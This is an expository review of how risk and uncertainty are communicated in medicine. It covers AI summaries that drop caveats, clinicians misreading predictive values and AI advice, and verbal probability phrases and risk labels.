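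About a third of the marked findings were firm statements that a condition was absent, so these percentages don't measure lost hedges alone. The researchers marked the findings with an automated procedure that was right about 82% of the time in a sample they checked. The models' failure doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding the hedges. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a finding was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time.

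AI summaries can omit risk figures completely. Ahamed, Ash and Matthews gave ChatGPT research papers on six medical procedures and asked for a short, simple explanation of the risks for an average patient (*Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*). None of the papers' percentages appeared in the explanations. The chemotherapy paper reported weakness in 95% of patients, but ChatGPT wrote that patients "may" feel weak.

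The researchers then uploaded a patient education article alongside each paper. With the same prompt, none of the 30 figures they were tracking appeared in the summaries. When the prompt named both files and allowed useful details from the paper, 27 appeared. GPT-4 and GPT-5 gave similar results. The researchers ran each test only once per model, but the large difference suggests that a doctor who wants the figures in a patient's summary should ask for them.

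Developers sometimes remove uncertainty on purpose. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes a system for simplifying medical text. Its developers prompt the model to delete confidence intervals and similar statistics in parentheses, but to keep the numbers of studies and participants. Readers can then see how large a study was but not how precise its result is.

Summaries can also drop limits on whom a finding applies to, including limits that matter to an 84-year-old. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared AI and human summaries of 100 medical articles. The odds of containing a generalized conclusion, rather than a restricted one, were nearly five times as high for the AI summaries. The published version also covers 4,300 AI summaries of abstracts, which were twice as likely as the originals to contain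 generalized conclusions. The human comparison used GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, all now old models.

Other comparisons favor the AI. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, a blinded randomized trial, assessors found two-thirds of ChatGPT's summaries fit to accompany the medical reviews they described, compared with one-third of the human ones. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* rated AI summaries of cancer research 89% faithful to their sources, against 62% for experts' plain-language summaries, but the AI summaries were scientific and the experts' came from a different dataset.

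Neither result shows that summaries keep caveats. The trial's assessors judged the summaries' overall information, detail and adherence to guidelines. The cancer study defined faithfulness as the absence of invented content, so a summary could omit every caveat and still score well.

### Caveats and generic disclaimers

Some AI tools attach the same warning to every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes". The warning is true, but it doesn't help a professional judge a particular answer, because it appears whether the answer is right or wrong. Yona and colleagues make a similar point about confidence scores. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone find the wrong answers.

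Suppose a caseworker gets 100 answers from a chatbot, 20 of them wrong. A disclaimer on all 100 doesn't help the caseworker decide which ones to check. If the chatbot instead put a warning on 30 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones, the caseworker could catch three-quarters of the errors by checking only those 30.

A note that the developers tested the tool on few patients over 80 falls between a disclaimer and a warning about one case. If the tool prints it on every result, doctors can ignore it for younger patients and may well have stopped reading it by the time they see an 84-year-old, to whom it applies. Since the tool already has the patient's age, it could show the note only for patients over 80.

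## How clinicians interpret predictive scores

A warning that appeared only for patients over 80 would reach the 84-year-old's doctor at the right moment, but the doctor would still have to work out what it meant for this patient. Researchers have mostly studied how doctors do this with ordinary medical tests. The arithmetic is the same when an AI model flags a patient.

### What a flag means when few people are ill

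Suppose a model catches 90% of the people who have a condition and wrongly flags 9% of those who don't. A clinic uses it on 1,000 people, 1% of whom have the condition.

- Ten people have the condition, and the model flags nine of them.
- The other 990 don't have it, and the model flags about 89 of them.
- Of the 98 people with a flag, nine have the condition, or about 1 in 11.

This share is the *positive predictive value*. It depends on the model's sensitivity (the share of cases it catches), its false-positive rate (the share of healthy people it flags) and the base rate (the share of people who have the condition):

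positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In this example, the probability of illness after a positive result is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891), or about 9%. This probability changes greatly with the base rate, even if the model's accuracy on ill people and on healthy people stays the same.

| People with the condition, per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
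|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 89 | 9% |
| 100 | 90 | 81 | 53% |
| 300 | 270 | 63 | 81% |

So the same model's flags could be mostly right in a specialist clinic and mostly wrong in a general checkup. The lack of a flag is much more informative when the condition is rare. In the first row, only one of the 902 people without a flag has the condition.

A calibrated probability already accounts for the base rate. If the model displayed one, the average for the flagged people in the first row would be about 9%. If the model only flags patients, the clinician has to do that calculation, and may know only that the model catches 90% of cases. The clinician could then easily make the mistake of telling a flagged patient that they have a 90% chance of being ill.

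### Estimates after a test result

*How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies published up to September 2013. Thirteen reported what share of participants correctly estimated the probability of disease from a test result, the test's accuracy and the base rate. That share ranged from 0% to 61%, and participants who were wrong after a positive result usually estimated too high. In one study, 56% of participants thought the disease more likely after a negative result than before it.

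Unfamiliar terms don't fully explain why doctors misread test accuracy figures. In the studies that offered a choice of definitions, at least three-quarters of doctors picked the right one for sensitivity. Whiting and colleagues suggest that people confuse the groups that the percentages describe. "90% of ill people get a flag" describes ill people, but it sounds much like "90% of people with a flag are ill".

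Experience did not reliably improve accuracy. Two studies found no difference between medical students and qualified doctors, and in another, 29% of newly qualified doctors were accurate, compared with 15% of more experienced ones. Most of the studies in the review gave a single group of people a written problem, so they can't show how often the same mistake happens with real patients.

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) used more realistic written cases in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. They asked 553 American primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors still in training, to estimate the probability of disease before and after a test. The table gives the median answers beside the ranges the researchers drew from the medical literature.

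| Suspected condition | Before the test: practitioners | Before the test: evidence | After a positive result: practitioners | After a positive result: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Poor blood flow to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

The practitioners' initial estimates of the probability of disease were too high, and for some tests they also adjusted those estimates too much after seeing the result. Morgan and colleagues separated the two errors by calculating each person's implicit *likelihood ratio*, the number by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease. For a positive mammogram, the typical practitioner multiplied the odds by 44, while the evidence supports a figure between 13 and 33. But the high initial estimate caused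 more of the error. Someone who began at 5% and gave the mammogram its correct weight would still end up between 41% and 63%, whereas someone who began at 0.25% and multiplied the odds by 44 would reach only 10%.

The exercise stress test for heart disease shows more clearly how practitioners overreact to test results. After a positive result, they multiplied the odds of disease by 21, about ten times as much as the evidence supports. An AI tool that calculates the starting risk from a patient's details could correct a doctor's misjudgment of that risk, but it wouldn't stop the doctor from overreacting to the next test result.

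Practitioners did badly even when the question supplied all the numbers. Morgan and colleagues asked them about a test for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test catches every case and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, so about 50 healthy people test positive for every one who is ill. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is therefore about 2%, but the median answer was 95%. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians in Istanbul also put the probability at 95% in a similar hypothetical question, and overestimated the risk in all six clinical scenarios.

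Such errors could affect treatment. 78% of Morgan and colleagues' respondents said they would treat the patient for heart disease after a positive stress test, though the true probability of disease was at most 11%. But they answered without calculators or reference works, and perhaps some doctors treat correctly without thinking in percentages. One participant said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". That doctor would have little basis for an answer if a patient asked how likely the disease was.

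### What HIV counselors told a client

*AIDS Counselling for Low-Risk Clients* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Ebert, 1998) adds evidence from real consultations. One of the team, a 27-year-old heterosexual man with no known risk factors for HIV, visited 20 public health centers in Germany as a client. Before taking the HIV test, he asked the counselors, 14 physicians and six social workers, what a positive result would mean.

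The researchers estimated that among 10,000 men like the client, one would be infected and test positive, and one would be uninfected but also test positive. A positive result therefore meant a 50% chance of infection. Of the 18 counselors who told the client how likely infection would be after a positive result, ten said it would be certain and another five put the chance at 99.9% or higher.

Eight counselors gave the same figure for the test's sensitivity and its positive predictive value, the confusion that Whiting and colleagues describe. Five others wrongly believed that repeat testing eliminated all false positives, and validly inferred from this that a positive result was certain. One physician said that about 0.1% of men like the client were infected, and that the test's sensitivity, specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative) and positive predictive value were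 all 99.9%. Those figures contradict each other, because in 1,000 such men one infected and one uninfected man would test positive, which makes the positive predictive value 50%.

A client cannot easily notice such a contradiction. Gigerenzer and colleagues recount a newspaper report of a young man in Dallas who became depressed and considered suicide after a positive result. About 18 months later, a doctor had him retested, and the result was negative.

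The researchers sent their findings to every counseling center in Germany, with guidance on explaining the test. Prinz, Feufel and colleagues later repeated the study with another undercover client at 32 randomly chosen centers (*What Counselors Tell Low-Risk Clients About HIV Test Performance*, 2015). Of the 30 counselors whose answers they analyzed, 18 said a positive result would be certain to be right, and only one gave a correct figure.

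The test had improved by then. A positive result for a low-risk man now meant a 96% chance of infection, or 25 men out of 26, so calling the infection "certain" was a much smaller error than before. The scoring was also strict, since it counted an answer of 99% as wrong. But the counselors had not become better at explaining the result.

In both studies, the client wrote down the counselor's answers during or just after the session, because the researchers made no recordings. The studies measured what counselors said, which may differ from what they understood. Some may have known about false positives and simplified their answers, though the contradictory figures suggest that many did not know.

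### Formats and training that help

Written feedback seems to have done little for the counselors, but presenting the numbers differently has worked better. All five studies in Whiting and colleagues' review that compared natural frequencies with probabilities found more accurate estimates with natural frequencies. One randomized trial also tested visual aids.

| How the trial presented the test's accuracy | Correct estimates |
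|---|---|
| Probabilities | 23% |
| Natural frequencies | 48% |
| Probabilities with a visual aid | 68% |
| Natural frequencies with a visual aid | 73% |

The visual aid helped more than the natural frequencies did, though this was only one trial. About half of the participants who saw natural frequencies without the visual aid still got the answer wrong.

Clinicians can also learn to convert probabilities into natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a computer tutorial that teaches this in under two hours, and its users did not show the usual decline in recall. In a column for the Association for Psychological Science, Gigerenzer writes that few medical schools teach Bayes's rule, the formula behind positive predictive value, and that most students who learn it forget it within weeks of the exam. Gigerenzer helped develop the natural-frequency approach, so independent tests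 of the training would be more convincing.

With an AI tool, the developer can do the conversion instead of the doctor. The screen could show that of 98 people flagged like this one, nine have the condition. The developer would need to know how common the condition is among the clinic's patients, which may differ from the rate in the data used to build the tool.

### Weighing a prediction against one's own judgment

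A doctor who understands a prediction still has to decide how much to rely on it. The 84-year-old's 30% risk of death within five years already takes age into account, so a doctor who raises it because the patient is old counts age twice. But the doctor may have reason to adjust for difficulty getting out of a chair, because the tool has no data on it. Suppose that among patients with a 30% score, this difficulty is twice as common in those who die within five years as in those who survive. The odds of death then double from 3:7 to 6:7, and the risk becomes 46%. In practice, the doctor rarely knows how much to multiply the odds by.

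Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, measured how well doctors combine their own judgment with an AI's. Twenty-one endoscopists watched 504 videos of bowel growths from real colonoscopies and judged whether each growth was an adenoma, which can turn into cancer. At least two weeks later, they saw the same videos with an AI diagnosis on the screen. The researchers compared the answers with laboratory examinations of the tissue.

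Correct AI advice multiplied endoscopists' odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while wrong advice multiplied them by 0.54. An endoscopist with a 70% chance of diagnosing a growth correctly alone would have about an 89% chance with correct advice and 56% with wrong advice. Across all the growths, correct and wrong advice together raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 39%.

The endoscopists followed good advice more readily than bad. Reverberi and colleagues concluded that the endoscopists weighed their confidence in their own diagnosis against how reliable the AI seemed for each growth. The tool displayed a label, such as "adenoma", rather than a probability, but the label could change from one frame of the video to the next, which may have been a useful clue to its reliability. Everyone saw the videos without AI first, so practice could explain some of the improvement, although nobody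 received feedback between viewings.

Studies in real clinics suggest smaller benefits. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a study of live colonoscopies in which experienced endoscopists classified 75.2% of polyps correctly and the AI 71.6%. When the two agreed, they were right 78.1% of the time. If there were only two possible answers and their mistakes were unrelated, that figure would have been about 88%. The doctors and the AI apparently tended to misjudge the same polyps, so a doctor who tells a patient "the computer agrees with me" may be offering less reassurance than it seems.

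Doctors also reject good advice. Baydili and colleagues report a randomized study with videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Endoscopists disregarded correct AI advice in 16% of cases. They also changed 9% of their initially correct assessments to wrong ones after seeing the AI's advice. The second error is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Urging doctors to trust AI more would reduce the first error but risk increasing the second, and urging them to trust it less would do the opposite.

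Experience may not protect against automation bias. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists more likely to misread mammograms, however experienced they were. The patient would then take the AI's mistake for a senior doctor's independent opinion.

The attention doctors give an AI tool can also change during a working day. Baydili and colleagues describe an analysis of 1,700 real colonoscopies, some of which used AI to highlight possible polyps. The AI improved detection in the first three procedures of the day, but not in later ones. The researchers suspected that doctors had tired of the alerts, though they inferred this from the timing and didn't measure it.

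Regular use of AI may also weaken doctors' own judgment. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* (2026) reports evidence from several centers on colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterward. This was an association in routine practice, so something other than AI may have contributed. If AI did cause the decline, doctors would be less able to catch the tool's mistakes before passing them on to patients.

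### What clinicians make of confidence displays

One remedy is to show doctors how confident the AI is in each case. In a study of polyp diagnosis that Baydili and colleagues summarize, AI predictions raised accuracy from 69.3% to 76.6%. How much doctors used the predictions depended on how the screen presented the AI's confidence and on whether consulting the AI was required or optional.

Doctors can misread a confidence score just as they misread a test result. Ankolekar imagines a radiologist whose AI system gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being cancer and shows a heat map of the areas that influenced the result. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist realizes that the output doesn't explain this.

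The 87% score may itself be misleading. Suppose the developers built the model with scans in which half of the nodules were cancerous, but only 5% are cancerous in this clinic. If nothing else differs, the same score corresponds to a 26% chance of cancer here. The radiologist needs to know both base rates to correct the score, and can't tell from a figure as precise as 87% that it needs correcting.

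Explaining an AI's reasoning can increase clinicians' trust in it without giving them better grounds for that trust. Baydili and colleagues describe a trial in which information about how an AI system had assessed pancreatic lesions made experienced endoscopists less skeptical of it, which helps only when the system is right. In a study of AI-written descriptions of polyps, agreement with experts' descriptions was 0.957 for one visual feature but only 0.167 for another, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. A doctor could repeat a partly wrong description to a patient as the reason for a diagnosis.

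AI summaries can also influence what clinicians look at. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 16 health professionals a year of simulated data on patients' exercise, sleep and blood pressure, with and without AI summaries. The summaries gave them a quick overview and a starting point for exploring the data. The professionals valued the time saved but worried about relying on the summaries too much. The study was exploratory and did not test whether the professionals missed anything.

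Clinicians may overlook even clearly written caveats. Zhelev, Garside and Hyde (2013), in *A qualitative study into the difficulties experienced by healthcare decision makers*, asked people to read a review of a medical test's accuracy and report its main points as if to a policy committee. Three clinicians who knew little about research methods tended to ignore the caveats and turn the findings into firmer statements with clear implications for practice. They also mixed in their own experience and drew some conclusions that the review didn't support. Three people are too few to show how common this is, but a note such as "tested on few patients over 80" could plausibly be lost this way before the consultation begins.

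### Descriptions and recommendations

An AI output can describe a patient's situation ("32% risk of depression") or prescribe what to do about it ("refer to a mental health professional"). The second is easier to act on, but it adds a judgment about what to do.

Benda and colleagues' example, the tool for depression after childbirth, has a 30% cut-off, and choosing that figure requires judging how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary referral. Of ten women at exactly 30%, three will develop depression and seven won't. Referring all ten is worthwhile only if the benefit to the three outweighs the burden on the seven. Using a 30% cut-off therefore means treating a missed case as about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. With a 10% cut-off, it would be nine times as bad.

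A nurse who passes on the recommendation also passes on this judgment, probably without knowing it. The woman may weigh the two mistakes differently, perhaps because she has been depressed before or because a referral would mean a long journey with a newborn. A description leaves that choice to her and the nurse, but the nurse must understand what 32% means, and the studies of test results suggest that many professionals would struggle with this.

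In an emergency, there may be no time for such a discussion. A clear instruction can save time if it is right, but the professional has less chance to notice if it is wrong. With a description, the professional still has to decide what to do, and can consider facts the system doesn't have.

The 84-year-old's decision about surgery is not an emergency. If the tool displayed "surgery not recommended" for anyone with a five-year risk of death above 25%, the doctor might never learn that this patient's risk was 30% or that the cut-off was 25%. A patient willing to accept surgery at 30% would then turn it down because the developers had chosen a lower cut-off.

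## How scores turn into categories and words

A tool that displays only "surgery not recommended" has already turned a score into a category. If it displays 30% instead, the doctor may do the same thing while talking to the patient. The doctor groups scores together, then picks a word for the group. Grouping the scores loses information, as shown earlier with the four groups of patients.

The word can add meaning that the score didn't have. A doctor could describe the 84-year-old's 30% risk of death by saying "you're at high risk" or "you're unlikely to die within five years", and both would fit. "High" compares the 30% with some idea of what is normal or acceptable, while "unlikely" means only that the patient will probably survive. A *verbal probability* is a word or phrase that stands for a probability, such as "unlikely" or "a good chance".

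### What doctors say aloud

For *How do family physicians communicate about cardiovascular risk?* (2011), Neuner-Jehle, Senn and colleagues had 22 Swiss family doctors record conversations with patients who smoked or had high blood pressure or abnormal blood fats. In 51 of the 70 complete recordings (73%), the doctors described the risk of heart disease in words alone. They added numbers in eight and used a table or graph, nearly always with numbers, in the other 11.

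It isn't clear how many figures the doctors discarded. Most of the patients were of an age that standard risk calculators cover, but the researchers let the doctors decide whether and how to calculate a risk. They did not report how many did. Some of the 51 may have turned a percentage into "high", while others may never have had one. Only 1.9% of the invited doctors took part. The researchers suspected that these volunteers were unusually interested in communication, in which case other doctors may use numbers even less.

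The format seemed to depend more on the doctor than on the patient. Of the 16 doctors who recorded more than one consultation, ten used the same format every time.

Patients who heard their risk described only in words typically rated their understanding at 94 out of 100. But when doctors and patients separately marked the patient's risk on a scale from 0 to 100, their answers differed by an average of 17.5 points. That average covers all consultations, including those that used numbers, so the gap can't be attributed to words alone. It suggests that patients can feel well informed without having the same risk in mind as their doctor.

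Doctors describe their practice differently when researchers ask them about it. *General Practitioners and Breast Surgeons in France, Germany, Netherlands and the UK* (Julian-Reynier, Bouhnik and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 2,094 replies to a questionnaire that asked family doctors and breast surgeons how they would explain breast cancer risk to a woman in a written scenario. Seventy-one percent said they would certainly or probably give her absolute risk as a number, and 43% said they would put it into words.

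The gap between 71% and a quarter is large, but the two studies differ in more than their method. A family history of breast cancer often leads to genetic counseling, where doctors may be more used to discussing figures. The questionnaire also listed the possible formats, so respondents only had to agree that giving a number was a good idea, whereas in a consultation they would have had to find the number and explain it.

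### One phrase, many numbers

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public interprets such phrases in English. The table shows the average interpretation of five phrases, and the lowest and highest individual answers in the few studies that reported them.

| Phrase | Average interpretation | Individual answers |
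|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0–80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 0–85% |
| Common | 59% | 10–100% |
| Probable | 70% | 20–100% |
| Very likely | 84% | 20–100% |

The average probabilities people assign to words like "rare" and "very likely" are in a sensible order, but an individual patient's interpretation may be far from the average. Some people assigned a higher probability to "rare" than others did to "very likely".

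Part of the explanation is that people are mostly consistent in how they use these words but differ from one another, according to reviews cited by van der Bles and colleagues. One person may always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. A doctor who uses "likely" in the same way every day therefore has little reason to suspect that patients understand it differently.

Context also matters, though the seriousness of the outcome seems to explain only a little of the variation. Andreadis and colleagues found that people put a "rare" severe event at 10% and a "rare" mild one at 14%. A larger problem is that a phrase may not make clear which event it refers to. *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* includes an extreme case, in which GPT-4, now an old model, converted "low risk" to 10% for a headache as a side effect but 85% for an investment rising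 in value. The second answer makes sense if "risk" means the risk of losing money. Similarly, a patient who is told that an operation is "low risk" could wonder whether the doctor means death, complications or the operation failing.

People also use some phrases for things they don't expect to happen at all. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people usually called an exam grade "improbable" when no student had received it, rather than when only a few had. A patient who hears that a complication is "improbable" may think it is impossible.

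Finally, phrases about probability direct attention either to the event happening or to it not happening. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would work as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. A doctor could choose either phrase in good faith and influence the patient's decision without changing their estimate of the odds, so a study that asked patients only for a percentage would miss the effect.

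### Giving words and receiving numbers

Psychologists have often reported that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. Juanchich and Sirota, in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, trace this finding to a few small experiments. In 1988, Brun and Teigen asked 66 Norwegian family doctors how they would tell a patient about a flu vaccine's chances of success, and 50 preferred words. In 1990, Erev and Cohen asked four basketball experts to predict events in games. Three used words for almost every prediction, and the fourth almost always used numbers.

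In 1993, Wallsten and colleagues asked the same people whether they preferred numbers or words when receiving opinions and when giving them. Of those asked, 70% preferred to receive numbers, while 45% usually preferred to give their own opinions in words. Words were therefore more popular for giving opinions than for receiving them, but they weren't the majority choice in either role.

Patients' preferences are also less clear than the usual summary suggests. Andreadis and colleagues found that in 10 of 12 groups, most people wanted numbers, either alone or with words. But among 210 cancer outpatients in one of the studies, 38% wanted both, 28% wanted only words and 16% wanted only numbers, so a doctor who gave just a percentage would have satisfied few of them.

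Juanchich and Sirota argue that many of the early experiments were also flawed because they made people choose between a vague phrase and an exact percentage. Anyone who wanted to be vague had to choose the phrase. When Du, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2013) offered a choice between phrases such as "possible" and ranges such as 30–40%, most people chose the ranges.

Juanchich and Sirota let people answer however they liked. In interviews, participants used only words for 83% of answers about facts they were unsure of, such as whether Reynes is a French village, but for 36% of answers about dice rolls and card draws, where they could work out the odds. In a later written experiment, another group saw a pie chart of the exact probability for each question and used only words for 42% of answers.

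This is mildly encouraging, because a doctor with a percentage on the screen may be more willing to give a number than one relying on experience. But these participants were members of the public, and they left out the exact probability about two times in five even though they had it in front of them.

It is less certain why speakers choose words. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, mention the belief that listeners can't handle numbers, the greater ease of using words, and perhaps a wish to make forecasts harder to prove wrong. Erev and Cohen tested the last explanation and found little support for it, since their basketball experts used words no more often when other people's money depended on the predictions. Neuner-Jehle and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that doctors may not be sure of the numbers themselves, which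 is plausible given the evidence on how clinicians interpret test results.

### "High risk" as a label

Some of the best experiments on category labels come from criminal justice. The Static-99R is a checklist for estimating whether a man convicted of a sexual offense will commit another. It is not an AI system. An evaluator adds up points for ten items, such as age and previous offenses, to get a total between −3 and 12, then reports the result to a court, which makes a decision that affects the offender.

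Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* describes an experiment in which Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014) asked 211 people who had reported for jury duty to read about an offender. Each participant saw a score of either 1 or 6, in one of three formats.

| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "Low" risk | "High" risk |
| Comparison with the typical sex offender | Three-fourths the rate | 2.91 times the rate |
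| Rearrested for a sexual offense within five years | 9.4% | 31.2% |

Participants rated the man with the higher score as significantly more dangerous only when they had read the category. The percentages made almost no difference, although one was more than three times the other. A score of 6 also led to higher ratings when described as "high" than when given in either numerical form.

The participants had strong beliefs before they read anything, so the results don't establish that labels exaggerate risk and numbers don't. Earlier research found that 75–80% of the public expect sexual offenders to reoffend, while the actual rate across many studies was about 11.5%. In this experiment, 95% of participants said the man would commit another sexual offense within five years. Of those who read that his rate was three-fourths that of the typical offender, almost 80% still said he was more likely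 to reoffend than other offenders. Both 9.4% and 31.2% should seem surprisingly low to someone who expects a rate of 75%, but neither figure seems to have changed many minds.

Labels therefore conveyed that one man was more dangerous than the other, which the figures failed to do. But "high" concealed that about 69 of every 100 men with that score had no such rearrest within five years. The researchers also warn that clinicians who use labels may start recommending a course of action to the court instead of describing the facts. A patient who hears "high risk" could likewise take it as advice against surgery. But patients may not have such fixed expectations about their own illness, so numbers might work better in a clinic than they did here.

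A label also depends on the cutoffs between categories, which can change. Hanson, Babchishin and colleagues (2017) created new categories for the Static-99R in *Communicating the Results of Criterion Referenced Prediction Measures*. *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend* lists the current five levels, in which a score of 1 is "average risk" and a score of 6 is "well above average risk". The man whom Varela and colleagues described as "low" risk would now be "average risk" with the same score.

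The new labels, such as "well above average", make the comparison with a group more explicit than "high" did, so a reader may ask which group. But a reader who thinks that most sexual offenders reoffend could still take "average risk" to mean that this offender probably will.

Percentages also depend on the choice of comparison group. The 31.2% in the experiment came from a group of offenders already considered high-risk. In routine samples, the five-year figure for the same score is 14.7%. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts who carry out these evaluations. Those who usually worked for the defense were more likely to favor the lower, routine figures and to favor reporting confidence intervals. So whether a court hears about the uncertainty in a score may depend partly on which side hired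 the expert.

### Phrase dictionaries

The usual remedy for vague phrases is an official list that gives each one a fixed range. NATO has one for its intelligence reports.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Highly likely | More than 90% |
| Likely | 60–90% |
| Even chance | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% |
| Highly unlikely | Less than 10% |

On this scale, the 84-year-old and a patient with an 11% risk are both "unlikely" to die within five years. The interval of 18% to 45% runs from "unlikely" into "even chance", so a doctor would need two phrases to include it.

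Official definitions of probability words also differ. "Likely" means 60–90% to NATO, 55–80% in American intelligence reports, and anything above 66% in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The European Commission's guideline for medicine leaflets defines a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1% and 10% of patients. A 5% risk is therefore "common" on a leaflet and "highly unlikely" on NATO's scale. Each definition suits its own field, since one patient in 20 is a high rate for a side effect, but patients read the leaflet using the everyday meaning of the word. In two studies with 1,053 participants that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, about 70% of interpretations fell outside the Commission's ranges. On average, people took "rare", officially at most one patient in 1,000, to mean about one in ten.

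Those readers may never have seen the official definitions. Mandel and Irwin showed people the definitions in the NATO scale, then a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, and asked what probability the analyst had in mind. People could look at the scale again before answering. When the forecast used only "likely" or "unlikely", 40% gave a best estimate within the official range. When it included the range, with or without the word, 69% did.

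Among readers who saw only the words, the typical estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". The scenario may have made this worse, because the forecast was that *half* the civilians would survive or die, and some people may have given that half as their answer. However, the forecasts with ranges also mentioned half the civilians, and far fewer of their readers answered 50%. People who checked the scale again before answering did better with words than those who didn't, but not as well as people who saw the range in the forecast.

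Wintle and colleagues found a similar pattern with 924 people and eight statements from American intelligence reports. They measured how much each reader's range for a phrase overlapped with the official range.

| What readers had | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| The phrase alone | 32% |
| A link to the dictionary | 39% |
| A pop-up with the range | 40% |
| The range in brackets after the phrase | 66% |

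Fewer than half of the people with the link clicked it, and those who clicked used it for about two of the eight statements. Even among them, the overlap was only 44%.

A patient in a consultation is usually in the same position as the readers in the first row. If a hospital told its doctors to use "unlikely" only for risks of 10–40%, they would become more consistent with one another, and a colleague who knew the rule could work back to the range, but the patient couldn't. The doctor could state the range each time, but the patient would then learn the risk mostly from the range rather than the word. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, adding the word to the range didn't improve readers' estimates. Whether clients do better with both is a question for trials of risk formats.

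Another approach is to base the definitions on how people already use the words. Wintle and colleagues asked 809 people what each phrase on the American scale meant, and used the answers to set new ranges. For "likely", the average best estimate was 75%. Definitions set this way would stop "rare" from meaning one in 1,000 when most people think of something far more frequent. But they can only match the average reader, and patients would still interpret the words differently.

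Standard words also need scores that mean the same thing across tools. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* cites evidence that similar tools for assessing sexual offenders don't necessarily put the same person in the same category, and that professionals vary widely in how they interpret "high risk". Researchers have proposed five standard levels as a common language for such tools. In *Improving Our Risk Communication*, Blais, Babchishin and Hanson (2021) applied these levels to a tool for predicting reoffending in general. Its scores corresponded reasonably well to four of the levels but never reached the fifth. People in the lowest level also had more problems linked to crime than that level's standard description implied. Two hospitals with different AI tools could have the same problem if they agreed only to use the words "high risk".

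### The case for words

Words can be more honest than numbers, which is the best argument for using them. Suppose a doctor has no prediction tool and only a general sense that the 84-year-old is frail. "There's a real chance you won't live five years" conveys roughly what the doctor knows, while "There's a 30% chance" sounds like the result of a calculation. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* cites research showing that people's intuitive numerical estimates are poorly calibrated and overconfident, so the 30% might be wrong as well as misleadingly precise.

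Intelligence analysts have raised the same objection. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian unit that began adding figures to its phrases in 2004, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members resisted at first because readers might think the numbers came from scientific measurement. They got used to the numbers over the eight-year trial. The head of the trial reported that the figures made uncertainty more transparent and drew more attention to the analysts' judgments.

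Words can also carry advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, and that numbers do the reverse. Some patients want the doctor's opinion more than a statistic, and for them a phrase such as "there's a good chance this will help" may be more useful. But a patient who wanted only the facts would also get the advice, without the doctor or the patient mentioning it.

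The argument that a vague word is more honest than a precise number is much weaker when the doctor is passing on an AI output. If the tool displays 30% with an interval of 18% to 45%, the doctor can say "somewhere between 18 and 45 people in 100." That isn't falsely precise, and it tells the patient roughly how large the risk is and how uncertain the estimate is, while "unlikely" leaves the patient to guess at both.

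Mandel and Irwin found support for this when they asked readers for the lowest and highest probabilities the analyst could have had in mind. The gap between the two averaged about 32 points and did not differ significantly between people who saw a word and people who saw a 30-point range. Words conveyed about as much vagueness as the range but were much worse at conveying where the probability lay.

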